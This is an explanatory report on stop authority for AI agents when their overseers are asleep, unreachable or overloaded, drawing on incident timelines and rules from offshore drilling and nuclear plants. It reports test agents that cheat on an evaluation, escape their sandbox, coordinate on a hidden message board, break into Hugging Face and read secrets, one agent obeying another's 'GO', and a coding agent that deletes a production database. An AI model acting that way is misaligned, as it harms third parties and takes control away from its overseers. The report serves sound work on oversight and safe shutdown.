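# Who can stop an AI system when its usual overseers are absent

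## What it means to stop an AI system, and when its overseers count as absent

Stopping an AI system means ending or suspending what it is doing, whether by pausing one task or shutting off the computers it runs on. The need arises mostly with AI agents, which take actions through software tools, often many in a row without asking anyone. Suppose a company, the agent's operator, leaves an agent to tidy its customer database overnight. At 3:10 a.m. an alert goes out that the agent is deleting records much faster than the job requires. The company has authorized one person to halt the work, and that person is asleep with their phone on silent. Two engineers on the night shift see the alert and have the passwords to shut the agent down, but they don't know whether they are allowed to.

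Whether the records survive depends on what safeguards, if any, the company set up weeks earlier. It might have given someone else the right to order a stop, set the agent's permission to delete to expire at midnight, or set the software to halt the job after ten minutes without a reply.

### Why people leave agents to run alone

Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent products, counted a system as an agent if it could work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change its surroundings directly, and cope with instructions that leave much unsaid. In practice, the index required at least three unaided uses of a tool and write access to a computer, meaning that the system can alter files and records as well as read them. Write access makes stopping urgent because an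 agent may have acted on its own mistake before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it.

Watching every step an AI agent takes would defeat the purpose of delegating to it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies and books meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she is doing her own correspondence again, but if she only reviews the overall pattern occasionally, she may learn of a breach of confidence long after it happened.

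Agents can also take on much longer jobs than they could two years ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

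According to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent spends working alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. If anything, this speed makes the overseer's position worse, because an agent could do those 27 hours of a person's work in one night.

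Naam (2026) disputes the horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. It found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. The dispute matters less for stopping an agent than it seems to, because it concerns how often agents succeed, and an agent has the same passwords whether or not it succeeds.

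Most runs are short. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions by real users, the median turn (the time from a user's message to the end of the agent's response) lasted about 20 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. These users were paying attention, since they objected to or corrected the work after roughly 46% of prompts. Larger tasks take longer. In preliminary tests for *AgentTime* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8, no longer a current model, took 85 minutes on average, with a range of 10 to 177, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes.

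Some runs are long enough to fill a night. The five research projects in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) each took 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to reach a draft paper. According to the logs, the AI never asked for permission and received no research advice from a person, who only entered an access key and opened the terminal. Such workloads were already common among the heaviest users inside OpenAI by the summer. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent Codex, the median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours in an average day, the equivalent of roughly three agents running around the clock. Usage outside the company was far lower.

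Consumer assistants now do unattended work for people who don't use command-line tools. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes Dots, personal agents that keep working after their user closes the chat. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and plugins can connect it to any of more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. In this example the Dot needs its owner only for the refund request and can do the earlier steps while the owner is away. Dots are on by default in the enterprise plan, so a company could have agents at work before it has decided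 who may stop them.

### What a stop leaves running

The word "stop" covers at least five different actions, and none of them halts everything.

| Action | What it does | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent at its current step, with its memory intact | Commands it has already issued; helper agents it has launched |
| Terminate | Ends the agent's process | Jobs it handed to other machines; any program that restarts it automatically |
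| Revoke credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys through which it reaches other systems | The agent itself, which can go on trying; sessions already open, on systems that don't recheck them |
| Disconnect | Cuts its machine off from the network | The agent on that machine, with whatever data is stored there; anything it set going elsewhere |
| Roll back | Returns data or software to an earlier state | The agent, unless someone has stopped it first; emails and payments that have already gone out |

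Someone who ends an agent's session can easily forget the software around it, which might set the agent working again a little later. In the five research projects, a separate management agent resumed the work 12 times after it had hit usage limits and twice after other interruptions. The experimenters in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) similarly kept an agent going for tens of hours. Their software automatically asked it not to stop whenever it declared itself finished, and reset the session every hour. Neither set-up was meant to resist a human.

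An agent is also unreliable at tracking its own deadline. In three of the research projects, after software had condensed the agent's conversation to save space, the agent mistook an old resumption message for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. The overrun was small, and in one case the agent noticed and withdrew the extra time, but the error is a reason to keep the clock somewhere the agent cannot write to.

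In practice a person needs several of these actions, and the order matters. In the overnight database job, the person would first revoke the agent's credentials, because that ends the deletions soonest. They would then terminate the agent and whatever restarts it. They would restore the records last, since an agent that still has its login could delete them again.

Stopping an AI system can itself do damage. If the engineers cut the agent off while it is moving records from one table to another, some customer records may be duplicated and others lost. The engineers therefore want a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half-finished. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, who thinks of a kill switch as a set of actions that can stop, isolate and "safely degrade" a system.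 He expects none of them to work unless the company has settled its policy beforehand.

That policy can include limits on what the agent does when it is alone. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that was triggered when the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent could inspect, report, build tools and do reversible local maintenance, but it could not publish, pay or make destructive changes to the system. This was a single demonstration by the system's own developers, but the principle is sound, because an agent can be stopped safely at almost any moment if every step it takes is reversible.

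### Being able to stop a system and being entitled to

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a stop. It can exist without the technical ability to carry one out, and vice versa.

The two engineers on the night shift, like anyone who can walk up to the server, are able to stop the system but lack the authority. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." It is harder for people to judge whether a stop is warranted, perhaps before they have all the facts. Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, because shutting a system down loses them money and helps their competitors. An engineer who knows this, and hasn't been told they may pull the cable, has good reason to wait until the boss is awake.

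Some users of browser agents are in the opposite position. They have the right to call off a request they have sent to Perplexity's Comet or to Browser Use, but Staufer and colleagues found that they cannot easily intervene or steer the agent until it finishes.

Their Index, published in February 2026, is the best available count of stop controls. Of the thirty agents, twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had no documented way: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six fall into neither count. IBM watsonx and n8n are also among six products whose deployed agents can start work on a trigger, such as an incoming email, and run with no person involved. On some business platforms, the only stop control halts every agent or withdraws the whole deployment, which is a hard decision for someone who suspects a problem with one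 agent in the middle of the night.

These figures are less certain than they look. Staufer and colleagues used public information as of 31 December 2025 and ran no experimental tests, so the twenty are controls that developers describe, which may or may not work under pressure. The four may also be easier to stop than they appear. The framework behind n8n is open source, and an operator who runs it on its own server can end the process there, even if the manual doesn't say so. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. The count also covers only whether a product can be stopped, not whether the customer knows who is allowed to stop it.

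### Five ways to be absent

An overseer is the person assigned to watch the system and step in. Overseers are absent when they cannot decide within the harm window, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible damage. A sleeping manager is absent if the harm window is ten minutes long, but not if it lasts until Monday.

An overseer who is asleep can decide once a loud enough call wakes them, but this takes some minutes and their first judgement will be groggy. An unreachable overseer is awake and competent but can't be contacted, perhaps because they are on a plane, their phone is flat, or the alert went to a channel that nobody reads at night. An incapacitated overseer is ill, injured, drunk or under anaesthetic. Incapacity can be the hardest kind of absence to detect from outside, because the person may still pick up the phone and give an order.

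An overloaded overseer is at their desk with the alert on screen but has no attention to spare for it. In one week of June 2026, nearly 29% of the OpenAI staff in *The Shift to Agentic AI* had five or more Codex agents running at once at some point. Monitoring is also the part of supervision that people do worst over long periods. Drawing on earlier research, Baum and colleagues write that attention drifts and anomalies come to look familiar. Even an attentive overseer who is reading the right alert can be too slow, since nine in ten of the turns in *SWE-chat* ended in under 90 seconds.

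The remedy depends on why the overseer is absent. A deputy can cover for someone who is asleep, out of reach or ill. A deputy helps an overloaded overseer only by taking over some of the agents, because a second person watching the same alerts adds little. No deputy can react in time to an agent that needs only twenty seconds to act, so the decision has to be made before the run starts.

Baum and colleagues base their account of oversight on that last point. They want the person in charge to set out beforehand the rules and limits the agent works under, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Their argument is philosophical and has no experiment behind it, but it is persuasive for any limit that software can enforce. Its weakness is that handing a matter back requires someone to receive it, and nobody is there to do so at ten past three.

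Whoever sets up a chain of command for a night when the usual overseers are absent has to start with how long a stop can wait. They then decide who may stop the system and restart it, who is next in line, and which permissions lapse unless a person renews them. Next, they work out how to wake the right person, how to keep alerts few enough to act on, and what happens when nobody answers. Finally, they find out which outsiders could cut the system off if the operator does not, and rehearse the whole arrangement.

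## How long a stop can wait: the speed of agents and the speed of people

A stop has to take effect within the harm window, before the damage becomes irreversible. The response time, from the first sign of trouble to the moment the system stops, therefore can't be longer than the harm window.

### Adding up the response time

When a person stops a system, five things happen in sequence. Somebody or some piece of software detects the problem, and a notification goes to the person on duty. That person acknowledges it, decides whether to stop the system, and carries out the stop. The times add up:

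response time = detection + notification + acknowledgement + decision + execution

Suppose the agent deleting customer records overnight deletes 2,000 a minute, the company has no backups, and staff could rebuild at most 60,000 records from old invoices. The harm window is then 30 minutes. The minutes in this table are invented to illustrate how the time is spent.

| Step | Afternoon, overseer at their desk | Night, overseer asleep |
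|---|---|---|
| Detection (software checks every five minutes) | 5 | 5 |
| Notification | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | 2 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 20 |
| Execution | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 46 |

The company can rebuild the 30,000 records it loses in the afternoon, but not the 92,000 it loses at night. Waking up and deciding what to do take up nearly all of the extra 31 minutes at night.

An operator should do this calculation for a bad night, because an average response time isn't useful when someone usually answers within five minutes but occasionally doesn't answer at all. To estimate the harm window, the operator should assume that the agent does damage as fast as its permissions allow.

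The operator can also lengthen the harm window, which is often easier than getting people to respond faster. If the software lets the agent delete only 100 records a minute, the 30 minutes become ten hours, which gives the overseer until morning to respond. If the company keeps a copy of the database on storage that the agent cannot reach, the deletions can be reversed for as long as the copy lasts.

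People disagree about how often an overseer would be too late to stop an agent. Some think operators are rarely unreachable, because paging someone takes minutes, a company can put several people on call, and most agents can wait. Others think agents act so fast that every human is in effect absent. OpenAI leaned towards the second view in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) when it called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It was writing about a break-in by its own agents, which offers evidence for both views.

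### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a table of the events, timed to the minute.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

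The first warnings came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a shared store of software packages as a message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On Friday 26 June agents gained administrator access to the store. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

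The agents carried on, and late on Saturday 4 July they overloaded the store and put it out of service. On Sunday OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC (12:50 p.m. in California, where OpenAI is based). This time they found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

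OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on Tuesday 7 July. Responders had identified the message board ten days earlier, but the leaders responsible for handling the incident did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

They reached Hugging Face in stages:

- **Friday 10 July:** By 09:41 UTC agents held 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users.
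- **Saturday 11 July:** At 04:38 they obtained confidential data from one of the company's production servers, the machines that run its live service. At 16:07 they ran their first command on one.
- **Sunday 12 July:** Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the afternoon they had credentials for production databases, the company's internal messaging and its code repositories.
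- **Monday 13 July:** At 00:50 they downloaded private source code.

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test and another similar test.

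On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, got in touch as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

OpenAI found out because its agents had also attacked its own systems. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. The table is based on OpenAI's record of what happened next, with California times added.

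| UTC | California | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 5:03 a.m. | The tool flags unusual account activity linked to the software store | – |
| 14:43 | 7:43 a.m. | Agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | 8:59 a.m. | Agents gain full control of a machine underneath the store's software | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | 9:48 a.m. | An agent creates an administrator account on the store | 4 h 45 min |
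| 17:00 | 10:00 a.m. | Agents control connections that other agents use to take the test | 4 h 57 min |
| 17:37 | 10:37 a.m. | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which would be accurate only if the investigation took most of those five and a half hours.

The harm window for the secrets was 2 hours 40 minutes, and the response took more than twice as long. This damage was partly reversible because a company can replace a stolen key, but an agent that has read the key can use it until then. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If the agents had used them to tamper with the tool, the responders might no longer have been able to see the activity they were trying to stop.

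The stop itself took a long time to complete. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 UTC on Monday, more than seven hours after they began ending the runs. In the first hours of that day they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six of the agents' own computing jobs. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked. An estimate of the execution step should therefore include the time it takes to remove all of the agents' access, as well as the time until someone starts the stop.

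OpenAI has since begun building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload. With such a tool on 19 July, responders would have had less to track down by hand.

### Whether anyone was absent

The usual overseers were present on 27 June. The alert reached people who investigated, understood much of what they saw, and decided to let the run continue. Agents first took data from Hugging Face's servers almost two weeks later. The on-call staff could have waited until Monday to ask a colleague and still have stopped the run more than a week before any data was taken.

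OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking would have looked like the test working as intended. Anyone watching an agent do unusual work may have a similar excuse, though responders to an ordinary break-in don't.

Members of both parties in Congress have criticised the decision. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it reckless to go on testing after detecting the behaviour, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that its systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it let evaluations continue each time. This is a little unfair about July, when OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations, repaired what it thought was the problem, and resumed two days later.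 The repair fixed the flaw that agents had exploited but did not address their continued search for flaws.

OpenAI has largely accepted the criticism. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the wording quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead.

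It is harder to say whether anyone was absent on 19 July. The alert came at five on a Sunday morning in California, but OpenAI does not state whether anyone was asleep, where the responders were, or when the first of them saw the alert. Someone may have acknowledged it within minutes and spent the next five hours working out what it meant. The tool had flagged odd account activity, and the link to ExploitGym emerged only later.

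The two explanations call for different remedies. If the responders were asleep, OpenAI needed a louder page or a second person on call. If they were awake and investigating, they needed permission to stop the run before they understood it. OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit on such uncertainty for its most serious alerts.

At Hugging Face, the problem was detection. Its security software produced signals during the intrusion, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's own analysis, nobody had connected them and the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have. The agents were inside the company's systems from Saturday to Monday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".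 This change suggests that weekends had been a weak point.

Better detection might have helped OpenAI too. The company now has software that reads its models' written reasoning as they work, and believes the software would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, and the company had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the software's detection of this behaviour. Even if the estimate is right, an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, and the staff who received the 27 June alert did not stop it.

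According to Casar, none of the agents alerted a human. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Some of the others declined on ethical grounds.

### Fast agents and slow break-ins

The attack's average pace was modest, although Hugging Face described it as operating at "machine speed". The company recovered about 17,600 actions from the 107 hours and 46 minutes between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, so the agents averaged 2.7 actions a minute, or one every 22 seconds.

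An average over four and a half days understates how fast the agents acted at their busiest. The daily counts given by noze range from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents averaged 5.3 actions a minute. These counts also cover only what Hugging Face could reconstruct. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board over roughly the same period.

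Nobody could have approved each action at that pace, but that wasn't necessary. Fortune (2026) reported, from Hugging Face's account, that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A member of the company's team told the magazine that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a mode that only simulates the result. A responder had to catch only the few steps that gave the agents new access, and these were often hours apart. On 11 July, 11 hours and 29 minutes passed between the first leak from a production server and the first command that agents ran on one, so someone paged at the time of the leak would have had hours to act.

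Some steps were quicker. Within 26 minutes of the leak, an agent had posted live Hugging Face credentials on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could pick them up. A responder might act within 26 minutes on a weekday afternoon if the software raised the alarm immediately. On a Saturday, when nobody had connected the signals, a responder had no chance of acting that fast.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside its systems. An operator that used the longer figure as its harm window would overestimate the time it had to stop the agents by about two days.

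On this evidence, the pessimists are wrong about the break-in as a whole. The agents succeeded by continuing through a weekend while people missed the signs or took hours to act on them, not by moving too fast for any human to follow. The optimists are right that there was time, but they tend to assume that someone who has time to stop a system will stop it. We can't tell from a single incident how often agents move too fast for people or how often people fail to use the time they have, and OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build more sophisticated groups of agents than these.

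### A database deleted in nine seconds

In other cases, an agent does its damage before a person can stop it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion happened in the afternoon, took nine seconds, and needed only one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

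The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent could have stopped and asked for help, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database.

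No chain of command could have responded in nine seconds. Even someone watching the screen would have needed to notice the command, understand it and find the stop button, and by then the data would have been gone. Cutting the connection halfway through would not have helped much either, because the agent had already sent the only command it needed.

The harm window was so short because of what a single command could do, not because the agent was fast. An agent that sent one command an hour could have done the same damage. Crane made much the same point, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's system let one command erase a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the agent's access key had broad permissions. If any one of these had been different, PocketOS might have lost nothing, or only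 data it could restore the same day.

It is less clear whether the loss was permanent. TechSpot describes PocketOS rebuilding its data by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a weaker source, adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. If so, the data was recoverable, though PocketOS could hardly have planned on that. Either way, the disruption to its customers lasted about 30 hours.

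### When a person is enough

A person can be an adequate safeguard against harms that take hours or days to become irreversible. The operator still needs software that detects trouble, an alert that wakes someone, and a person who knows they may order a stop on suspicion. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of harm, as was the agents' reading of secrets on 19 July. A responder who had halted the ExploitGym runs within two and a half hours of that morning's alert would probably have protected those secrets.

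For harms that take seconds or a few minutes, people have to set up safeguards before the agent starts. They can withhold the permission, require a second person's confirmation, or keep backups where the agent has no access. They can also have software halt the agent automatically when it crosses a limit, but the software has to act before the damaging command takes effect. In the PocketOS deletion, an automatic stop one second after the deletion began might still have been too late. A rule that blocked the command would have worked however fast the agent acted.

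In many cases people don't need to act as fast as the agent, because the agent can wait for them. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a test environment. If it had stopped at the login problem and left a message, a developer could have fixed the problem that afternoon or on Monday, and only a routine task would have been delayed. The ExploitGym agents had no reason to hurry either. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training its agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

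Waiting for approval works only if the agent accepts it from the right person. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. No human was reading the board, and nothing in the system prevented another agent from answering in a human's place.

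An operator should therefore not rely on the agent to wait when it could destroy something in a single step. The operator should also assess each of the agent's permissions separately, because some may be harmless overnight and others not. The agent that tidies the customer database can safely flag duplicate records at any hour. It can merge them at night if it keeps the originals, since an overseer then has days to reverse a mistake. If it can delete records permanently, the company should either withhold that permission until someone is at work or cap the deletion rate so that the damage by morning is small enough to repair.

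## Who may stop the system, and who may start it again

A company can give the authority to stop an AI system to one senior person, to whoever is on duty, or to anyone who sees danger. For the overnight database job, that could be the operations manager, the engineers on the night shift, or every employee.

A senior person usually best understands the consequences of a stop, and if only they can order one, it is clear afterwards who made the decision. But nobody can order a stop while that person is asleep, and even when awake they may not have direct access to the evidence. An engineer on duty is awake, near the controls and able to read the alerts, but may hesitate to act without the boss, and the company has to pay for every hour of cover. If anyone may stop the system, the people who notice trouble first can act, such as a support worker whose customers' records are vanishing. But there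 will also be more mistaken stops, and each person who sees the alert may assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

A company can let many people stop the agent while giving very few people restart authority, the right to let it run again.

### Why restarting needs fewer people than stopping

A mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a missed one. If someone halts the database agent needlessly, the agent can do that night's tidying the next day, but if nobody halts it while it is deleting the wrong records, the company may lose them for good. If a mistaken stop costs $500 and a missed one costs $500,000, then 900 needless stops would cost the company $450,000, which is still less than the cost of one missed stop.

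Restarting an agent too soon is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because waiting loses some hours of work while a premature restart exposes the company to the original danger again. A reasonable suspicion is enough to stop an agent, but whoever restarts it should know what went wrong and whether the repair fixed it. OpenAI did not know this when it resumed its tests on 7 July.

The number of people who hold each power matters too. If any of ten people can stop a system, the most worried of them decides when it stops. If any of them can also restart it, the least worried can undo that stop within a minute.

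*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication. The paper warns that a steep gradient can keep junior people from voicing concerns, yet it recommends steeper gradients for tasks that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. Both pieces of advice make sense if rank matters for letting the agent act but not for stopping it. The agent should need a senior person's approval to delete or to resume, but even the most junior employee should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

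If any employee can stop the agent, an employee with a grudge, or an attacker posing as one, could halt it every night. The company can require a login and record who stopped what, which makes misuse easier to trace but doesn't prevent it.

### Who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Explosions and fire killed 11 people, and the rig sank two days later. Its emergency disconnect system was supposed to seal the well and release the rig from it, cutting off the fuel for the fire.

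The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces part of the confusion over who could use the system to a clerical error. The Marshall Islands, the rig's flag state, had classified the rig in a way that allowed two commanders. The offshore installation manager, who ran the drilling crew, was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master (the ship's captain) took over when it was under way or in an emergency. Command therefore had to pass from the manager to the master just as an emergency began, which did not happen on the night of the explosion.

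After the explosions, Christopher Pleasant, the supervisor of the seabed equipment, came to the bridge and told the master that he was disconnecting. The master answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing," referring to the emergency disconnect system. Pleasant pressed the button anyway, but the hydraulic power had gone and the rig stayed attached. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the master asked him for permission to disconnect and received it. Pleasant said he had already pressed the button. According to the Coast Guard, the master didn't know that he had the authority to disconnect.

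Others on the rig were no clearer. *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported testimony from Daun Winslow, a senior official at Transocean, the rig's owner, that crew members were waiting for orders to disconnect. Another witness, pressed by the head of the inquiry on the importance of knowing who is in charge in an emergency, replied, "It never occurred to me to ask."

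The timing suggests that the confusion on the bridge did not cause the loss of the rig, because the disconnect system no longer worked by the time anyone there argued about using it. The Coast Guard wrote only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision to disconnect. According to the inquiry's second volume, available from BSEE, the US regulator of offshore drilling safety, the crew detected the flow at about 9:42 p.m., some eight minutes before the explosions. Investigators found no evidence that anyone used the driller's panel to try to disconnect. They also thought that the drilling crew would usually be better placed than the master to judge when to disconnect.

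A useful stop would therefore have had to come from the drill floor within those eight minutes. Clear command on the bridge would have helped only if the drillers had warned the bridge early enough. An operator can make the same mistake by naming one commander for its AI agents and giving no authority to the engineers who see the first signs of trouble.

### Everyone may stop, one person may restart

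In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) wrote the asymmetry between stopping and restarting into US regulations. Sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of title 30, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, create two kinds of authority.

Under stop-work authority, everyone on an offshore facility, including contractors, has the right and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way.

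One person at a time holds ultimate work authority, which is the final say over the facility. Work resumes only when this person determines that the danger is over, and someone must put the decision in writing. If several facilities are attached and working together, one person holds the authority over all of them. Everyone must know who that person is, including when the authority passes to someone else, as it could in an emergency on a rig like the Deepwater Horizon.

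In the Federal Register (2013), the regulator, BSEE, explained why it rejected two proposed changes to its rules on stopping and resuming work. One commenter wanted the immediate supervisor of a task to decide when it could resume. BSEE refused because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety of the whole facility. The supervisor may know the task better, but is also likely to be the person whose schedule is slipping. Other commenters wanted to limit stop-work authority to risks that were "significant" as well as imminent. BSEE declined, partly because significance is difficult to quantify. A worker who had to decide whether a risk was significant before stopping work would lose time.

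An operator of AI agents could copy most of this. People would obey a stop first and argue about it later, one named person would decide whether and when to restart, and the reasons would be recorded. The threshold for a stop needs changing, because an agent can delete every customer record without putting anyone in imminent danger. The regulator also insisted that the holder of ultimate work authority be at the facility. With software, it matters more that this person can see the agent's logs and the state of the systems it has touched.

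### Reactor crews and assembly lines

Nuclear plants give the authority to trained people on duty. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from the US nuclear regulator, only licensed operators may operate the reactor, and a crew is on shift every night, weekend and holiday. They can shut the reactor down from the control room.

Sometimes the people who may stop a system are required to stop it. Federal reactor rules, in a copy posted by CustomsMobile, define minimum performance levels for safety equipment. If equipment falls below one of these levels, the company that holds the licence must shut the plant down or follow a remedy permitted by the plant's technical specifications. Nobody has to show that an accident is coming, only that the plant has crossed a limit. This protects the person who acts, because they can point to the limit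 instead of defending a hunch. OpenAI's on-call staff had to rely on their own judgement on 27 June when they advised that the test could go on.

The NRC's manual also describes how plants keep the operators who hold this authority in practice. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the instruction of an active operator before standing watch alone again. If a crew member is unexpectedly absent, the plant may run below its minimum crew for no more than two hours, and only if managers act immediately to fill the gap. The shift manager is responsible for the plant's safe operation and controls the on-site activities that affect it.

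A company won't hire a full crew to watch one database agent, as a nuclear plant does for its reactor, but it can name in writing an engineer for each shift, have those engineers practise stopping the agent, and set numerical thresholds at which they must stop it.

Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example of giving everyone the authority to stop work. A worker who spots a fault pulls a cord above the line to call a team leader. If they can fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station, the team leader cancels the call and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops when the car reaches that point. The worker doesn't have to be sure the fault justifies a stop, because someone more experienced arrives within moments to check.

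Assembly-line workers pull the cord for small problems, such as a part that doesn't fit, so it is routine. Offshore stop-work authority is for imminent danger, and a worker could go years without using it. Someone who pauses an agent every week over minor doubts will probably find it easier to do so at three in the morning than someone who rarely does.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

When people depend on a system from minute to minute, a mistaken stop may do as much harm as a missed one. If a hospital uses an agent to send urgent test results to doctors, a needless stop could delay someone's treatment. If an agent balances supply and demand on a power grid or times a city's traffic lights, switching it off without warning could cause the blackout or collisions that people were trying to prevent. It would be reckless to let every employee stop such systems.

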